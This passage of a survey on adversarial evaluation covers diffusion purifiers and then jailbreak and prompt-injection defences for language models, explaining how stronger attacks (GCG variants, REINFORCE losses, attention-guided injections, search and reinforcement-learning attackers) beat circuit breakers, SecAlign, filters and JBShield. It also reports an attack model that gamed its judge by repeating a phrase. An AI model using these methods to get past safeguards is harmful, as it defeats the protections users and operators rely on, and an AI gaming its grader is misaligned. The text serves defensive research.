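|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 60.25% |
| None | 20 | 10 | 47.27% |
| None | 200 | 20 | 41.02% |
| Noise added before denoising | 20 | 10 | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 20 | 10 | 35.25% |
| All of it | 20 | 1 | 16.80% |

A longer attack with more averaging removed 19 points without any knowledge of the noise. An attack with full knowledge of the noise removed another 24 points, even though it took only 20 steps, leaving about 17.

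Knowing only the initial noise helped the attacker by less than two points, because the denoising steps still added noise that the attacker couldn't predict. Liu and colleagues also tested DDIM, a denoising method that adds no noise of its own, so the initial noise is the only randomness. DDIM kept 42.19% accuracy when the attacker didn't know that noise, only five points less than the purifier in the table, but it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker did. An attack that doesn't know the noise can therefore make two purifiers look similar when one removes much less of the adversarial change.

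An earlier fixed-noise test seemed to show the opposite. Lucas and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for DiffPure with a single fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise, and concluded that most of its robustness came from denoising rather than randomness. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy without an attack, so their attack had barely worked. They used DiffPure's published code, so their gradients probably came from the adjoint method, which computes them poorly. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its denoising steps normally add noise too. If their seed didn't fix that noise, the purifier was still partly random. The later attacks are better evidence, because a weak attack can't explain accuracy of 17% or 24% on a fully deterministic purifier.

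### Why averaging falls short

Random noise affects a purified picture far more than an attacker's change does. When Liu and Wei purified one picture with different noise, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they purified slightly different versions of the picture with the same noise, the correlation was 0.93. The noise accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the output as the changes to the input did.

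Each noise draw therefore sends the picture to a different place, where the classifier's boundary lies in a different direction. This is why the best attacks for two draws have a correlation of only 0.08, and why an averaged attack has a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for a particular draw, an angle of about 80°. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.02, so the averaged attack still captures something the draws have in common.

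A simple model shows why more averaging can't close the gap. Suppose that each draw has one best direction and that any two of these have correlation $c$. If an attacker averages the best directions for $n$ draws, the result has the following correlation with the best direction for a new draw:

$$\rho_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{c}$, not 1. With $c=0.082$, the correlation is 0.22 for 15 draws, 0.27 for 128 and 0.29 for infinitely many. The measured correlation of 0.17 is lower than the model's value for 15 draws. This isn't surprising, because real attacks follow a curved loss instead of averaging finished directions. More samples could probably raise the measured correlation somewhat, but an attacker who doesn't know the noise would still be far from the best direction.

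Experiments show the same levelling off. Liu and colleagues found that averaging more gradients brought the attack closer to the best direction and lowered accuracy, but by less and less. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients and 200 PGD steps. Accuracy was 45.83% with 20 gradients per step and 45.64% with 40. With 20 gradients per step and 400 steps, it was 46.16%. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so sampling noise was probably no longer limiting the attack.

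### The cap model

Liu and Wei explain the residual with a geometric model. Consider all changes of $\ell_2$ size $\epsilon$, which form a sphere around the picture. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at this scale, it cuts a cap off the sphere, and the changes in the cap are the ones that fool the classifier. The centre of the cap is the best attack direction. If the boundary is at distance $\gamma$ along that direction, then a change at angle $\theta$ to it succeeds when

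$$\cos\theta > \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}.$$

If the boundary is halfway to the edge of the budget, the cap contains every direction within 60° of its centre. An attacker who knows roughly the right direction can easily land inside the cap, but a random direction in 3,072 dimensions almost never does. The averaged attack, at about 80° from the centre, also misses, and would succeed only if the boundary's distance from the input were at most 17% of the budget.

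Each noise draw has its own cap, so a single change must lie in many caps to work reliably. If the centres of the caps are perpendicular, the best single change for $n$ draws has a component of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$ towards each centre. It fools all $n$ draws only if $n$ is less than $(\epsilon/\gamma)^2$, which is 4 when the boundary is halfway ($\gamma = \epsilon/2$). A picture can therefore be easy to attack when the noise draw is known and still have no single adversarial example that works for most draws.

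To test the cap model, Liu and Wei took an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier and found an adversarial change for each of 1,000 pictures. They then gradually turned 100 random changes towards the adversarial one, keeping their size the same. If the cap model is right, accuracy should fall suddenly as the changes enter the cap. On average, it fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the range of mixtures between random and adversarial, so the edge was fairly sharp.

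The evidence for the model is thinner on purifiers. The residual shrank as attacks became better aligned with the fixed-noise attack, but every realistic attack had a correlation of about 0.2 or less. The only other point was the fixed-noise attack itself, which has a correlation of 1 and a residual of zero by definition. Liu and Wei filled the gap with artificial mixtures of random and adversarial changes. Real attacks did better than mixtures with the same alignment and size, so the boundary is not flat, and attacks exploit its curvature. The model explains why a poorly aligned attack usually fails, but it can't give exact success rates.

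### How shrinkage protects a picture

The accuracy that survives fixed noise has a different source. When an attacked picture and the original are purified with the same noise, the results are close together. However, Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the unpurified originals. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards.

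They measured this by adding random changes within the 8/255 budget, which have a typical $\ell_2$ size of 1.00. After purification with fixed noise, the results lay a typical distance of only 0.24 from their centre. When the noise varied, the distance grew to 3.28. The purifier shrinks the neighbourhood of a picture, but fresh noise moves the whole neighbourhood each time, which hides the shrinkage.

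Most of the shrinkage comes from the denoising. With DiffPure's usual settings for CIFAR-10, the first stage, which adds noise, shrinks any change by only about 5%. Liu and Wei followed a random change through the denoising and found that it shrank quickly at first, then more slowly as what remained came to resemble natural variation, which the denoising mostly preserves.

If this shrinkage is what protects the classifier, it should predict how many pictures are still classified correctly under attack. A purifier that shrinks a change to 0.231 of its original size effectively reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a change the undefended classifier could withstand at each purified picture, and used this to predict accuracy without attacking the purifier. The table compares three denoising methods at DiffPure's usual noise level. DDPM adds noise before and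 during denoising, DDIM adds it only before, and the reverse-only version adds it only during denoising.

| Method | Share of a random change that remains | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under fixed-noise PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predicted order is right, and two of the three predictions are close. The relation also holds between methods at different noise levels. DDPM with 150 noise steps instead of 100 left 0.201 of a random change and kept 35.3% accuracy, almost the same as the reverse-only version with 100. DDPM with ten steps left 0.552 and kept 0.1% accuracy. This is good evidence that the surviving accuracy is real, because gradient masking wouldn't make a measurement of random changes predict the result of an attack.

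The prediction can be too optimistic, since an attacker looks for the directions that shrink least. This probably explains some of the six-point error for the reverse-only version. The error may be larger on ImageNet, where the method predicted 42.2% accuracy for DDPM but the fixed-noise attack reduced it to 29.5%. Accuracy without an attack also differed between the two tests, at 73.6% and 68.5%, so they may have used different settings.

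Developers can increase the real part of the protection by adding more noise, which makes the purifier shrink adversarial changes more but loses detail. When Li and colleagues raised the noise level of a DDIM purifier from 100 to 150 steps, its accuracy under an attack that didn't know the noise rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while its accuracy without an attack fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Liu and Wei's fixed-noise accuracy for DDIM also rose, from 10.9% to 15.6%, so some of this gain is probably real. Developers can also train the denoising network on adversarial changes. Liu and colleagues did this and improved accuracy whether or not the attacker knew the noise.

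### Should the attacker know the noise?

The two teams that fixed the noise disagree about what the result means. Liu and Wei count only the fixed-noise accuracy as genuine and attribute the rest to masking. Liu and colleagues consider unpredictability a second source of robustness and suggest strengthening it. When they added an extra noisy correction to each denoising step, DiffPure's accuracy under attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, though accuracy without an attack fell by four points. The attack used only 20 steps, so noisier gradients may explain part of the gain.

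The objection to the fixed-noise test is that real attackers rarely know the noise. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could work it out from the seed or the initial state of the random number generator, but a careful defender can keep both secret. In that case, the relevant figure for an attacker with one attempt is the 41.02% in Liu and colleagues' table, or Li and colleagues' 45.83% for DiffPure. The 16.80% measures how much protection would remain if the secret leaked.

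Keeping the noise secret gives much less protection against an attacker who can resubmit the same picture until one noise draw leads to an error, since this attacker never needs to learn the noise. Kassis and colleagues point out that a login system might block someone after ten failures, but a spam or phishing filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't. They report 17.19% for DiffPure when one error in ten purifications counts as a failure. That this is almost the same as Liu and colleagues' fixed-noise figure is a coincidence, because the attacker in the fixed-noise test knows the noise and doesn't rely on repeated attempts.

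A majority vote over many purifications removes most of the advantage of retrying. A defender who votes over 128 fixed draws may also be able to publish all of them and lose little. In the simple model above, a change aimed at 128 known draws has a correlation of 0.30 with the best direction for each of them, only slightly more than the 0.27 it has with the best direction for a draw the attacker has never seen.

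Liu and colleagues tried something similar by attacking 128 known noise draws at once, and the loss rose much less than when they attacked one. Their attack took a single step and they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the result is only weak support. But it agrees with what Lucas and colleagues found for randomised smoothing, where reusing the same noise made little difference once the defence voted over five or more copies.

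If this holds under stronger attacks, Liu and Wei apply the label of masking too broadly. A vote over fixed draws is a deterministic classifier, so any adversarial examples it removes are really gone, even if each draw still has adversarial examples of its own. The part of the residual that a vote preserves would then be real robustness of the combined classifier, though not of any single purification. Kassis and colleagues measured 47.72% for DiffPure with 128 votes, which suggests that this part is substantial.

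## Language model safety defences under stronger attacks

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word. This weakens gradient attacks on language models, including undefended ones, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, a user words such a request so that the model complies anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so a higher number means a weaker defence. Most tests set no perturbation budget, although some limit how much text the attacker may add.

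### Why text weakens the gradient

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the loss changes as an embedding moves. But the points between embeddings don't correspond to any text, so the attacker can't change the text by moving an embedding slightly.

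Suppose the token at position $i$ is $a$, with embedding $E_a$, and the attacker considers replacing it with $b$. The gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, $\nabla_{e_i}L$, gives the estimate

$$L(\text{with } b) - L(\text{with } a) \approx (E_b - E_a)^\top\, \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

This is the same first-order estimate that FGSM uses, but the vocabulary fixes the size of the change. On an image, PGD can take shorter steps until the estimate is accurate.

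For example, suppose each embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $2 - e + 2e^2$, which the attacker wants to lower. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 2 and the slope is −1. The linear estimate of the loss for a token at 1 is therefore 1, but the real loss there is 3. A step to 0.25 would lower the loss to 1.875, but no token has that embedding.

The standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an accurate gradient would make a single candidate enough, but GCG tests 512 at each step. Over the usual 500 steps, it tests 256,000 candidates to choose about 20 tokens.

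Even the gradient's shortlist of swaps may not help much. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, ran the search with and without guidance from the gradient, and on average the loss fell almost equally fast. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a small model, and the swaps that helped were similarly spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking. That experiment had no defence, so the poor ranking came from the text setting itself.

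But the gradient isn't always useless. Li and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. They halved the part of the gradient that passes through each layer's main computation and left the part that passes through the shortcut around it unchanged. The share of attacks that produced exactly the intended words rose from 54% to 72%. When they reduced the shortcut part instead, the share fell to zero. If the gradient carried no information, neither change should have mattered this much.

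Discrete tokens fit the broad definition of gradient masking because they make a correctly computed gradient unreliable for finding existing adversarial inputs. But every text model uses discrete tokens, whether or not it has a defence.

### A loss that only approximates the goal

The attacker also needs a loss, and no formula measures whether a reply is harmful. GCG instead picks the opening words of a compliant reply, $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and tries to make them likely. For an input $x$, its loss is

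$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

A model can produce the target words and then continue harmlessly. In Li and colleagues' tests, GCG made the model output the exact target in 54% of cases, but only 38% of attacks led to a harmful reply. At least 16% of attacks therefore produced the target without a harmful reply. An attack can also succeed without producing the target, since a harmful reply can begin with other words.

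Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed reply with the expected harmfulness of the replies that the model actually gives:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where $R(y)$ is a harmfulness score from another language model. They kept the rest of GCG unchanged, and its success rate roughly doubled on two safety-trained Llama models.

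When an attack optimises for a fixed reply, even a perfect search can end at an input that produces the chosen words and nothing harmful, so a better gradient can't fix the problem. With the saturated cross-entropy loss of an image classifier, a perfect search would still find an adversarial example, because the loss is highest where the classifier is most wrong.

### Test cases with known answers

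In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how strong text attacks were by building cases where a successful attack was known to exist.

The researchers used GPT-2, a small early language model, because it took little compute to run. They put up to a million random token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, one at a time, and recorded what the model produced next. They then chose an output that had appeared only about once in a million tries. The attack had to find any sequence that produced this output, and the random search had already found at least one.

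The table shows how many of these cases two leading attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, solved.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The better attack missed almost nine out of ten solutions, and still missed more than two-thirds with ten times as many tokens. The cases were deliberately hard, with rare solutions, and both attacks are older than GCG. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to later attacks or larger models, but these two attacks could fail often even on a model with no safety training.

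The same attacks can have low success rates even against a model with no safety training. When the attacker's tokens came before the user's question, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time against a LLaMA chat model with no such training and 6% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. The low success rates against Vicuna, at most 8%, had seemed to show that its safety training worked, but they are not enough to establish that.

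Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. PGD on the picture succeeded every time on all four systems. One of these, Mini GPT-4, passes its pictures to an unchanged copy of Vicuna. The same language model that had resisted text attacks therefore gave toxic replies when the attacker had a continuous input. This doesn't prove that a text would have the same effect, because a picture can produce embeddings that no token has. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too.

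### Masking and weak tests

An evaluation can understate a language model's weakness for several reasons. The defence may have masked the gradients, making them less useful to the attack. The attack may search badly or use a loss that doesn't match its goal. Or the evaluators may have only tried a fixed list of attack texts that worked on older models, without searching for new ones.

Of these problems, only masking is a property of the defended model. The others can also make an undefended model look safe, so it helps to run the same test without the defence. Changing one part of the attack at a time also helps. If the attack succeeds much more often when only the loss changes, the old loss was at least part of the problem.

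### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a training method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, redirect the internal activity that normally leads to harmful text, so that the model can't complete a harmful reply. The original evaluation included attacks in embedding space, where the attacker can feed the model any embeddings, including ones that match no token. These attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time against a protected Mistral model and 9.6% against a protected Llama 3 model.

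Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered these figures suspiciously low. The attack worked in embedding space, where no discrete tokens obstruct the search, and had no limit on the size of the change. In other fields, such attacks should always succeed. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a filled ballot bubble into a blank one.

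The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, so the researchers first switched to using only the sign of each gradient entry, as PGD does. They also started the attack from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated letter. These two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 without extra computation. The researchers then generated a reply after every fifth step, 20 for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The success rate reached 100% on both models.

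Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies is harmful is fairer here than it was for randomised purifiers. Each reply came from a different version of the attacked input, so a harmful reply shows which version works. However, more replies give the automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 successes by hand and found one reply that had been wrongly judged harmful, though other replies to the same request were harmful.

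It's unclear whether the original attack failed because of masking. Taking signs could have improved the attack because circuit breakers had left gradients that were very small or uneven, or because the original step size was wrong. Schwinn and Geisler changed the steps and the starting point together and reported no gradient measurements, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

The 100% figure is also of little use for comparing models that have circuit breakers with models that don't, because the same attack succeeded every time on three models without them, including a safety-trained Llama 2. An attacker also needs the model's weights to supply arbitrary embeddings, so the attack is realistic against a model that anyone can download, but not against one that accepts only text from users.

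The text attack GCG succeeded 2% of the time against the protected Llama 3 model with its usual loss, and 50% of the time when Geisler and colleagues used expected harmfulness as the loss instead. The new attack still used gradients to choose discrete tokens, so neither discrete tokens nor masked gradients can fully explain the earlier failure. The new loss needs more computation at each step because the attack has to generate replies, but a mismatch between the old loss and the attack's goal is the most likely reason for most of the gap. Circuit breakers may widen that mismatch. If they act only once harmful content starts to form, they can leave the compliant opening words likely while preventing the harmful text that normally follows.

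### Defences that separate instructions from data

Pandya and colleagues found a similar problem with defences against prompt injection. StruQ and SecAlign both train a model to obey instructions from its user and ignore any that appear in the data it reads. The GCG attack succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

The new attack scored each candidate input on the model's attention as well as on the probability of the desired output, which had been the only criterion before. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, and the attack favoured inputs that directed it to the injected instruction. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model.

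The attack could add 25 tokens, rather than the 20 in the original tests, and place them on either side of the injected instruction. This may explain some of the improvement, since GCG also broke both defences more often with more tokens, though it remained less effective than this attack. The attacker also knew the model's weights and all the text around the injection, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. But SecAlign's near-zero figure was measured against the same type of attacker, so that assumption doesn't explain the difference.

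This case is closer to masking than the circuit breaker result with text. The attacker still wanted particular words in the output, and the old loss measured that, but its gradient was a poor guide and a different internal signal was a better one. Feature Scatter had a similar weakness, since PGD did better when it followed only part of the usual loss. It is unclear how much of the problem SecAlign created, because the comparison of guided and unguided search suggests that GCG's gradient is weak anyway.

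### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In the broadest re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for attacks that came closer to working. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly revised its most promising earlier attempts. The fourth came from more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

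The next table covers defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The "fixed" column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack text, and the "search" column gives the success rate of the search attack with up to 800 queries. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. The other four defences are separate filters that look for injected instructions.

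| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

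The first row is the best evidence against testing with fixed lists. The standard text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. If someone had added a useless defence to this model and tested it with the standard text, the defence would have appeared to block every attempt.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the early scores of Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Both add text around the input without changing the model's weights, so they have no obvious way to damage its gradients. The early scores also came from fixed attack texts, which don't use gradients. Masking is unlikely to explain the early score of Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, for the same reason. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

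Filters raise a related problem because the output of a filter that only allows or blocks a text is flat except where the decision changes, like that of a classifier that returns only a label. Nasr and colleagues note that a pass or fail score would have reduced their search to random guessing. To give the search a measure of progress, they supplied it with the filter's confidence, the model's replies and a grade from another language model.

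Among the 12 defences, Data Sentinel may come closest to gradient masking. It gives a separate model a secret phrase to repeat along with the incoming data, and treats the data as unsafe if the model fails to repeat it. In the original evaluation, it caught almost all the attacks, which were GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks. Under a reinforcement learning attack, the attack's scores were uniformly low at first. The attack then found a few partial successes and improved quickly, until the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one. Against other defences, the scores rose gradually. A long flat stretch gives a gradient-based attack little guidance, which could explain the original result, but Nasr and colleagues didn't measure Data Sentinel's gradients.

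### Gradients, search and people

No defence faced all four kinds of attack, so the results don't give a full ranking. Only RPO, which adds a protective text found by optimisation, was tested with both gradients and reinforcement learning. GCG, a gradient attack, succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, so RPO hardly obstructed gradients. The researchers didn't use GCG on any other defence because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, which shows that the model's weakness extends to ordinary text.

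People and the search attack were tested on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition also shows that an average success rate can mislead, because an attacker needs only one input that works. In some challenges, the share of submissions that worked rounds to 0.0%, yet someone succeeded in every challenge.

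With every defence in the table, GPT-5 Mini kept some resistance to the search and withstood it better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would break it too, which is plausible given the human results, but they didn't run one. Their conclusion that defences which only add text give no robustness beyond that of the undefended model seems slightly too strong, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. But separate runs of the search varied a lot, and people attacking the same model had no consistent difficulty with Spotlighting.

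PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it often interfered with legitimate work. With it in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Successful attacks on that model typically took 46 queries, up from 13. An extra 33 queries won't deter a determined attacker, though Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters may still stop careless ones.

### JBShield and its replacement

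JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It computes one score for signs of a harmful topic and another for signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high. The JBShield paper reports that no attack succeeded against a Llama 3 model, not even a version of GCG adapted to the detector.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that the developers didn't fully describe the adapted attack or publish its code. Derya and Sunar built several attacks themselves, using GCG's search with different losses. One that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector caught nearly every attempt. Another that only lowered the harmful-topic score reached 50.0%. Their final attack did both and reached 53.4%, or 30.7% when JBShield's step for correcting the model's internal activity was also on.

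They conclude that an attack needs both parts, but their figures don't support this. They calculated each success rate only from the requests for which the search produced a candidate, which were 94 of 100 for the simpler attack and 88 of 100 for the combined one. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 requests. The evidence against JBShield is still strong, because either attack is enough to refute a claim of a zero success rate.

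JBShield's gradients were clearly usable. When the loss included the harmful-topic score, the same search pushed that score below the alarm threshold for every candidate in the best run. The original figure therefore came from an attack that optimised the wrong objective. Requiring two high scores for an alarm also made the attack easier, since lowering one was enough, and the jailbreak score stayed high throughout.

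Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that is closely tied to refusing. RTV measures how closely the activity lines up with this direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $f$. It compares $f$ with the average $\mu$ for known prompts using the Mahalanobis distance,

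$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f-\mu)},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. RTV computes this distance separately for harmless and openly harmful prompts, and raises an alarm if a new prompt is far from both. It leaves the openly harmful ones to the model, which normally refuses them.

With its threshold set for about 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts that had beaten or been aimed at JBShield. Two new attacks designed with full knowledge of RTV succeeded only 4% and 7% of the time, despite taking about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker faces a real conflict, because weakening refusal changes the same internal activity that must look normal to avoid an alarm.

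This is the best result for any defence in these re-evaluations, but it is fairly weak evidence. The same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, and they tested only one model and used only GCG's search method. RTV also caught only 58% of the jailbreaks from an existing method that writes natural-looking text, even though those jailbreaks weren't adapted to RTV.

The adaptive attacks may also contain an error. Derya and Sunar describe one term of the loss as pulling a prompt towards the harmless ones. But in the printed formula, that term shrinks as the prompt gets farther from them, so minimising the loss would push the prompt away. Of the several weights tried for this term, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. This may only be a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, the 7% comes from an attack weakened by part of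 its own loss.

Even with the right formula, the test would not cover attackers who can choose arbitrary embeddings. Derya and Sunar note that such attackers have beaten detectors that apply the same distance to a model's raw internal activity. They leave testing RTV against such attackers to future work.

### Why evaluation is harder than for images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Attacks on language models have no goal as clear as causing a wrong label and no limit as clear as a perturbation budget. A reply can be harmful whatever the user wrote, so evaluators have no natural reason to restrict attackers to small changes to a prompt.

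It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. Running an image classifier confirms an adversarial example, but most tests of language models use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and this judge can be wrong in either direction. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, which makes a model look weaker than it is. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can look stronger than it is, because the judge tends to miss the same harmful replies as the filter.

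A strong attack can also exploit the judge instead of the model. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning system learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which had nothing to do with the defence. The researchers therefore checked their reported successes by hand. Such checks become more important as optimisation improves, because better optimisation finds flaws in the scoring as well as in the model.

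Companies can also update commercial models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an attack on the same system. If the attack fails, the team may be unable to tell whether a new defence or an unannounced change stopped it.

Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences while the goals and limits remain so vague. For prompt injection, some designs avoid the problem by restricting what the whole system can do. The model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new actions. This protection comes from the order of the steps and doesn't depend on an attacker's search failing. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But the approach suits only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can decide what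 to do.

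## Audits of many defences at once

Re-attacking a single defence can show that masking inflated its robustness claim, but estimating how often this happens requires testing many defences by the same rules. At ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly. Nine papers are too few to give a precise rate, and later audits had more mixed results.

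### Thirteen defences from three conferences

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from ICLR and two similar conferences, and found stronger attacks on all of them. By then, nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The new attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the defence papers. Twelve of the 13 teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

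The paper explains what went wrong with each defence but doesn't count how many failed for each reason. The rough grouping below is by main problem, which is partly a matter of judgement because some defences had several. Percentages in the table are accuracy under attack unless labelled otherwise.

| Defence | Main problem with the original test | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Masked gradient | 50% to 0.16% |
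| Error-correcting codes | Masked gradient | 57% to under 5% |
| ME-Net | Masked gradient | 50% to 32% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | Masked gradient | 24% to under 0.5% |
| The Odds are Odd | Wrong loss | Detection rate from 71.4% to 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Wrong loss | Every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Wrong loss | 55% to 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Wrong loss | 0% on CIFAR-10, with no attacks detected |
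| Ensemble diversity | Badly tuned attack | 48.4% to 0% |
| Mixup inference | Attack left out part of the defence | About 57% to 43.9% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Attack left out the defence | As easy to fool as an undefended network |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Probably a faulty attack program | Barely harder to fool than an undefended system |
| EMPIR | Unclear | 13.5% to 1.5%, with a smaller budget |

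Masking was therefore the main problem in about four of the 13 cases. One was the error-correcting codes defence, which combines several networks. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradient numerically unstable. The developers argued that masking was absent because accuracy fell as the budget grew. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss reduced accuracy to below 20% at the ordinary budget, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

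Asymmetrical adversarial training had usable gradients, but the original attack followed the wrong ones. The defence trains one detector for each class, and one version chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and widened its lead over the others. More steps and restarts then lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the search was already working well.

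The ensemble defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its developers had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary fooled the ensemble on the remaining pictures.

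Masking's share was smaller than in 2018, perhaps because researchers had learned to use BPDA and EOT. But Tramèr and colleagues deliberately chose varied defences, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

### AutoAttack on published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the developers had claimed, and for the other it was 0.03 percentage points higher. Most of the drops were small, with a median of 3.9 points. Some may be partly due to different test pictures, because some of the original papers reported results on only a subset of the test set. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, including eight for which it fell by more than 30. Six of the 13 ended at about 1% accuracy or less.

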